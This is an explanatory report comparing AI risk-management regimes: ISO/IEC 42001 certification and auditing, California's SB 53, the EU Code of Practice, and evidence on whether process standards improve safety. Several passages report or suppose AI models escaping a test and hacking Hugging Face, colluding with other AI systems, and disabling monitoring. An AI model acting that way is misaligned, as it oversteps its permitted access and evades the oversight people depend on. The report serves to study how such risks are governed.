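Public bodies can use their purchasing power in the same way. A city that buys CV-screening software could accept bids only from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which would give suppliers a strong commercial reason to obtain one. The certificate covers how the supplier manages AI, so the city would still need to set performance requirements for the software.

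Contracts protect third parties less well. A rejected job applicant is not a party to the contract between the employer and the supplier, and usually cannot enforce it. A large supplier may also refuse to negotiate with a small employer, or use the contract to shift legal risk to the employer. Colorado's new law limits such shifting by voiding clauses that make one side pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. In discrimination cases, the law divides fault between the software's developer and the employer in proportion to each one's responsibility.

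### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

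The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The first is incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. The law does not require the developer to adopt any particular standard, so a developer could apparently write that it had studied the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and preferred its own methods.

The developer also sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one developer's framework rules out releasing any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a set of simulated cyberattacks, while another's allows up to 50 per cent. If each has a model that completes 30 per cent, only the first would break the law by releasing it. But it could raise its threshold to 40 per cent, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

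SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures determine which harms a developer must consider, but they don't limit how likely those harms may be. A developer can comply whether it accepts a yearly chance of one in 1,000 or one in a million.

The words "comply with" still matter because they turn a company's promises into legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking such a promise by not publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. An outsider can check this by comparing the company's framework with what it has published, though a published assessment might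 still be wrong about the danger.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). For a developer just above the revenue limit, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

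None of the American laws described here fixes an acceptable level of risk. They do fix other things:

| Law | Role of recognised standards | What a company has to show | What the law fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, now repealed | Support for a claim of reasonable care | A risk programme consistent with a framework such as NIST's | Yearly impact assessments |
| Colorado's 2026 act | None | Notices, records and human review | 30 days for the notice of a rejection, three years for records |
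| Texas's act | Support for a defence | Discovery of the violation by its own review, and substantial compliance with a framework | Prohibited uses |
| California's SB 53 | A subject the developer must address | A published framework, and compliance with it | The size of a catastrophe |
| California's SB 813 | A basis for voluntary audits, which courts may consider | Nothing, unless it wants to use an audit in court | The deadline for auditor criteria |

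### Models without an intended purpose

The makers of the warehouse vehicle and the CV-screening software can start a risk analysis with what could go wrong in one known use. But a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, might summarise CVs, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Under prEN 18228, the European draft standard on risk management, analysis starts from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, which for a general-purpose model could be almost anything people do with text.

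The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The strictest apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Providers of these models must assess and reduce that risk. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission endorsed in 2025, explains how. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Code's listed risks include major accidents, loss of control, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. Providers can therefore start from a possible disaster and assess whether their model could contribute to it.

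The provider first identifies the systemic risks its model might pose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the sources of risk to consider include models that adapt as they learn and models that collude with other AI systems. The provider then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how its capabilities could lead to harm, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm.

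Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has defined and justified itself. These are normally measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The provider must also leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

For example, a provider might treat cyberattack risk as unacceptable once a model completes 50 per cent of a set of simulated attacks. If a new model completes 44 per cent, the provider may release it with a safety margin of five percentage points, which brings the figure to 49 per cent, but not with a margin of ten, which brings it to 54 per cent. The Code requires a margin but does not set its size, the 50 per cent limit or the list of attacks.

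The Code is nevertheless closer to a safety standard than SB 53. A developer could satisfy SB 53 with a rather loose description of its thresholds, while a signatory to the Code must define criteria, justify them and act on the result. An assessor could object that a provider had no safety margin or had ignored its own limit. The assessor would find it much harder to show that the limit was too high, because researchers have little evidence about how test scores relate to real attacks.

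A harmonised standard could at least give all providers the same tests, but as of October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, and providers may use it to demonstrate compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* says the Code also carries a presumption of conformity, but the Commission says only harmonised standards do.

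### A broad duty turned into a checklist

Some of the Code's commitments are vague enough to need their own guide. Commitment 8 requires providers to assign clear internal responsibilities for managing systemic risk, allocate appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

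The report combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the measure about responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it. This measure requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

Assessors can check a duty to "define clear responsibilities" much more easily once they know which four to look for, and two assessors looking at the same organisation chart should mostly agree. They could ask who owns the risk of cyberattacks, who checks that person's work, and whether the provider has described both roles in its safety framework. If the same manager holds both roles, they could ask how the check can be independent.

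The other two measures, resources and risk culture, are harder to assess, and the report offers implementation priorities for them but no such checklist. An assessor can measure how much the safety team receives of resources such as staff, money, information and computing power, but someone still has to decide whether, for example, 2 per cent of the company's computing power is enough. It is unclear how to measure risk culture. Staff surveys might help, but employees who fear their managers may give reassuring answers.

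A provider could also fill all four roles with capable people who then agree to accept a high risk. The checklist makes it easier to find out who made that decision, which matters if something goes wrong, but it gives no grounds for rejecting the decision.

### Paperwork or gradual precision

Critics worry that binding companies to vague texts mostly rewards good paperwork. A company with a large legal department can document a weak safety programme better than a small competitor can document a strong one. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton" of hard law around softer technical standards, and see threats to both its substance and its legitimacy.

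Laws like SB 53 also give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises to publish a loss-of-control assessment for every model breaks the law if it misses one, so promising only to "consider appropriate disclosures" is much safer legally. Future frameworks could become less specific as a result.

Supporters of the laws can reply that vague duties become more precise with use. Once developers publish their thresholds, outsiders can compare them and ask why one is so much higher than another. Court cases, regulators' questions and accidents then show where the rules are too loose. Negligence law developed largely this way, without anyone first writing a complete list of precautions.

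Events in 2026 partly support this reply. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the incident. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is a specific gap that legislators can close.

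Illinois has also gone beyond California. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in the US to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits begin in 2028, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

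The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and how they changed their practices afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power itself.

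But duties can also become weaker. Colorado's legislators dropped the duty of care before any court could interpret it, and California's removed the safety standards from SB 813. Duties don't necessarily become more precise over time, because the companies that would have to meet stricter rules can lobby against them.

The reply is most convincing for harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace. Warehouse collisions meet these conditions, so lawsuits could gradually show suppliers what counts as reasonable care. But rejected job applicants often do not know they have a claim. Kaminski and Selbst add that the AI Act contains no individual right of redress, which gives European courts fewer chances to clarify the Act. For catastrophic risks, lawsuits could provide lessons only after a catastrophe, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

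For those risks, legislators would have to set minimum requirements in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that federal agencies develop standards from companies' best practices, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. Such an agency could start from published frameworks. If most developers refused to release a model that completed 20 per cent of the simulated attacks, the agency could make that the limit for all developers, or require the developer that allowed 50 per cent to prove that its safeguards compensated for the higher limit.

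## What certification checks and whether process standards improve safety

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has convinced outside auditors that it runs a working system for managing AI. The auditors do not certify that the company's models are safe. The certificate could still be useful if companies that manage risk systematically cause less harm, and studies from other industries suggest that they often do. But no published study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework makes AI systems safer.

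### From application to certificate

If the CV-screening company wanted a certificate, the auditors would follow the rules reproduced in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies.

The company first proposes a scope, which could be all its products or only the hiring software. It also lists the controls it uses in a statement of applicability. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the company should not be able to leave out the team that trains the model.

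The company must also declare any relevant information it cannot show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides it cannot audit properly without this information, the audit cannot take place until the company arranges access.

In stage 1, the auditors study the company's documents, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch people work and examine records to check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. For example, if a procedure requires a fairness test before every software update, they might ask an engineer how the test works and then look for the results.

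The auditors normally see only a sample of the records. Suppose the company released 200 updates last year and skipped the fairness test for ten of them. If the auditors choose 20 updates at random, they have a 34 per cent chance of finding no skipped tests. The rules require them to tell the company that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain.

If auditors find a skipped test, they record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement. The company must find the cause and correct it. The certification body must verify the correction of a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan to correct a minor one. People who did not carry out the audit make the final decision on certification.

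The audit checks, among other things, whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. The auditors could object if the software exceeded the company's own limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, but they would have much less basis for objecting if that limit were lax.

The certificate normally lasts three years. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere, for example, runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 and identifies the version of the statement of applicability it covers. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities but not necessarily the whole system.

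### The rules for the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of all management systems. Accreditation bodies such as NABCB can use both standards to decide whether a certification body is competent.

ISO/IEC 42006 includes rules meant to keep auditors independent. So that auditors don't check their own advice, a certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name. But the client still pays for the audit, so the certification body has a commercial reason not to be too demanding.

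The standard also has an annex for calculating the minimum audit time. A team can divide the hours among its members but cannot reduce the total, which makes it harder for certification bodies to compete by offering quick audits.

Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and have at least a year's experience with AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. The team as a whole must know about AI risk management, in particular ISO/IEC 23894, even though that guideline is optional for companies.

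One year's experience with AI is probably enough for an auditor to check whether a company ran its fairness tests, but it seems too little to judge whether a developer has underestimated the risk that its newest model could help with cyberattacks. The audit team can bring in technical experts, but only to advise the auditors. Until the end of 2027, lead auditors may also count information-security audits in place of the AI audits they would otherwise need.

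### What a developer's certificate covers

Some companies obtained certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced one in November 2024 for four named services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed in January 2025 and described its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks (Anthropic, 2025).

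A certification's scope can be much broader than four services. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that the company's management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models" in its role as a producer and provider of AI. A customer can infer that OpenAI has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records for this work, and that auditors found the system good enough to certify.

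A customer cannot infer from ISO/IEC 42001 certification that a particular OpenAI model has passed a safety test. The standard sets no maximum rate of false answers, successful attacks or biased decisions. If OpenAI released a new model the day after an audit, the model could fall within the certification's scope even though the auditors had seen none of its test results.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows how loosely a certificate is tied to any one model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot was first certified in March 2025 and passed again the following year with no nonconformities. Between the two audits, according to Neowin, Microsoft added Anthropic's models to the product, which had previously used only OpenAI's. The auditors could reasonably approve how Microsoft chose and monitored its suppliers, but their approval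 gives little information about how often the OpenAI or Anthropic models make mistakes.

To prevent this misunderstanding, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certificates to state that they do not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a company may not print the certification mark on a product. A supplier's certificate also does not cover its customers. AWS tells customers that using its certified services does not certify them, so the CV-screening company would need its own audit to be certified, even if it ran all its software on AWS.

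Certification may be more useful after something goes wrong. The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system. If a certified developer's model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did in 2026, the auditors could ask who approved the test, whether the company found the cause, and what it changed. A company that expects these questions may investigate more carefully.

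### Whether certified workplaces are safer

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to assess risks, set objectives and audit themselves, but it set no limit on harm. It is a useful comparison because researchers can count workplace injuries.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined whether certified workplaces in the United States had fewer injuries. According to an earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, the researchers combined data from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. BSI, which sells certification, says they compared certified organisations with uncertified ones of similar size and in similar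 industries.

Two things were going on. Workplaces that already had fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent. A researcher who looked only at injury rates after certification would mix these effects together. Suppose the rates per 100 workers were:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 4.0 | 3.0 | −25% |
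| Uncertified workplaces | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |

Afterwards, the certified workplaces have a third fewer injuries than the others, but they were already safer before certification, and injuries were falling everywhere. If the certified workplaces had followed the general trend, their rate would have fallen to 3.6. The actual rate of 3.0 is 17 per cent lower, which is a better estimate of the effect of certification.

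Even this comparison can mislead. A new factory manager who cares about safety might replace dangerous machines and apply for a certificate in the same year, and certification would then appear to have caused the improvement that came from the new machines. The cause matters less to a buyer choosing a supplier, because a certificate can identify a safer factory even if it did nothing to make the factory safer. But a legislator considering compulsory certification needs to know what effect certification itself has.

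Other results are mixed. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved, and the gains were larger in companies with more complex and tightly connected operations. In Iran, however, only one of three certified companies became safer after certification, and injury rates across six companies were no lower in certified years. That sample is small, but it suggests the American results might not hold everywhere.

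### Laws that require a plan

Laws avoid part of the selection problem because companies cannot opt out. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories using toxic chemicals to review their production and plan how to reduce pollution. The laws generally let the factories choose their own targets and methods.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases in states with and without laws requiring plants to plan how to prevent pollution. Plants subject to these laws reduced their releases by about 30 per cent more than the others, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. State pollution-prevention programmes as a whole, including voluntary ones, cut average releases by an estimated 11 to 15 per cent.

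These figures may also overstate the laws' effect, because states that passed them could have had other environmental policies or more concerned voters. Plants also reported their own releases, so some of the reduction could reflect differences in how they counted. Still, the findings are encouraging for process rules, because a plant required to study its waste could discover that it was throwing away chemicals it had paid for.

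Food producers using an approach known as HACCP identify the points where contamination could occur and monitor them. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite evidence that foodborne illness fell after regulators required such plans. But the American rule for juice also requires producers to reduce the most relevant germs by a factor of 100,000. Its success is therefore evidence for combining a process with a fixed limit, which the general AI standards lack.

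### When process rules should work

In 2003, Coglianese and Lazer developed an influential theory of process rules, which they called "management-based regulation". Design rules work best when companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and performance rules work best when the regulator can measure results. Management-based regulation is most attractive when companies differ widely and results are hard to measure.

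Coglianese and Crum apply this theory to AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a known road, and management-based rules to a leash, which allows movement as long as someone keeps hold of it. They think AI has too many uses for regulators to know where all the guardrails should go. Software can also comply with a fixed rule without achieving the rule's purpose. If a law banned hiring software from using an applicant's race, the software could still discriminate by using postcodes.

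They still accept some fixed rules, and write that it would be reasonable to expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same performance test as any other brakes. The theory therefore supports a fixed stopping test for the warehouse vehicle. Its case for relying on management rules is much stronger for general-purpose models.

Management-based rules also depend on companies taking the work seriously. Coglianese and Crum warn that, without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" and produce plans only for show. Auditors need information about how a company trained and operates its model. The rules should also be stricter for systems that are more dangerous or have caused harm before. Companies have more reason to plan well when they would bear much of the cost of an accident.

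The conditions fit the two running examples and general-purpose models unevenly:

| Condition | Warehouse vehicle | CV screening | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses too varied for one rule | No | Partly, since jobs differ | Yes |
| Results hard to measure | No, for contacts and missed detections | Partly, since people disagree about fairness | Yes, for rare disasters |
| Company knows more than the regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
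| Company bears much of the cost of harm | Partly, through lawsuits and lost sales | Seldom, since few applicants discover the harm | Not for the largest disasters |
| Outsiders can tell good management from paperwork | Mostly, by comparing records with tests | Partly, with access to applications and results | Doubtful for new risks |

### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

Fixed rules are difficult to apply to the developers of the most powerful models because the models have many uses and the companies know far more about them than regulators do. But there are only about a dozen such developers, so a regulator could examine each one closely, which would be impossible with tens of thousands of factories.

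They are much less likely to meet the condition about costs. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money itself, but an AI developer may bear only a small part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost to society is $10 billion a year. The developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million a year. It would have a financial reason to reject a precaution that eliminated the risk for $200 million a year, even though everyone else would gain far more than that.

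Outside oversight is also difficult. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the human driver was apparently watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more tests at night. That is plausible because reviewers know that cars are driven at night, but a reviewer of a model with unfamiliar abilities may not know which test is missing.

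### How developers' safety frameworks score

Many leading developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how developers identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they govern the process.

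The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so developers could improve considerably just by copying one another. Almost none of them set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified when they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks. The lack of a numerical risk limit is also the main gap in the general AI guidelines.

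Anthropic was among the twelve and already had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a developer can be certified and still score 35 per cent or less on these criteria. The two assessments are compatible because the certification auditors checked Anthropic's management system against a standard without risk limits, while Stelling and colleagues looked for such limits in its published framework.

The scores measure the documents, not the developers' conduct. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions it does not publish. Other experts might choose different criteria, and developers have had a year to revise their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, assessed conduct as well as documents in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Its panel gave no company a grade above C+.

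### Measuring the effect of the AI standards

Nobody has yet shown whether a better framework or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leads to fewer accidents. All the outcome evidence Coglianese and Crum cite for management-based regulation comes from outside AI. ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, and AI companies have no equivalent of the injury records American employers keep.

For warehouse vehicles, researchers could run such a study fairly soon. Each fleet in the running example has 7.3 contacts with people a year. If certification reduced contacts by 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 50 certified fleets and 50 similar uncertified ones for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need records from before certification, to separate the effect of certification from the tendency of careful firms to apply for it.

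For CV screening, they could submit the same set of test applications to certified and uncertified companies and compare the results for men and women. This would not depend on rejected applicants noticing that something was wrong.

Catastrophes caused by general-purpose models are too rare to show whether certification prevents them, so researchers would have to study warning signs, such as models that disable monitoring or escape from tests. Certified developers might appear worse at first, because companies with good monitoring find more incidents. A fair comparison would require every developer to look for the same kinds of incident with similar effort and to report all they find.
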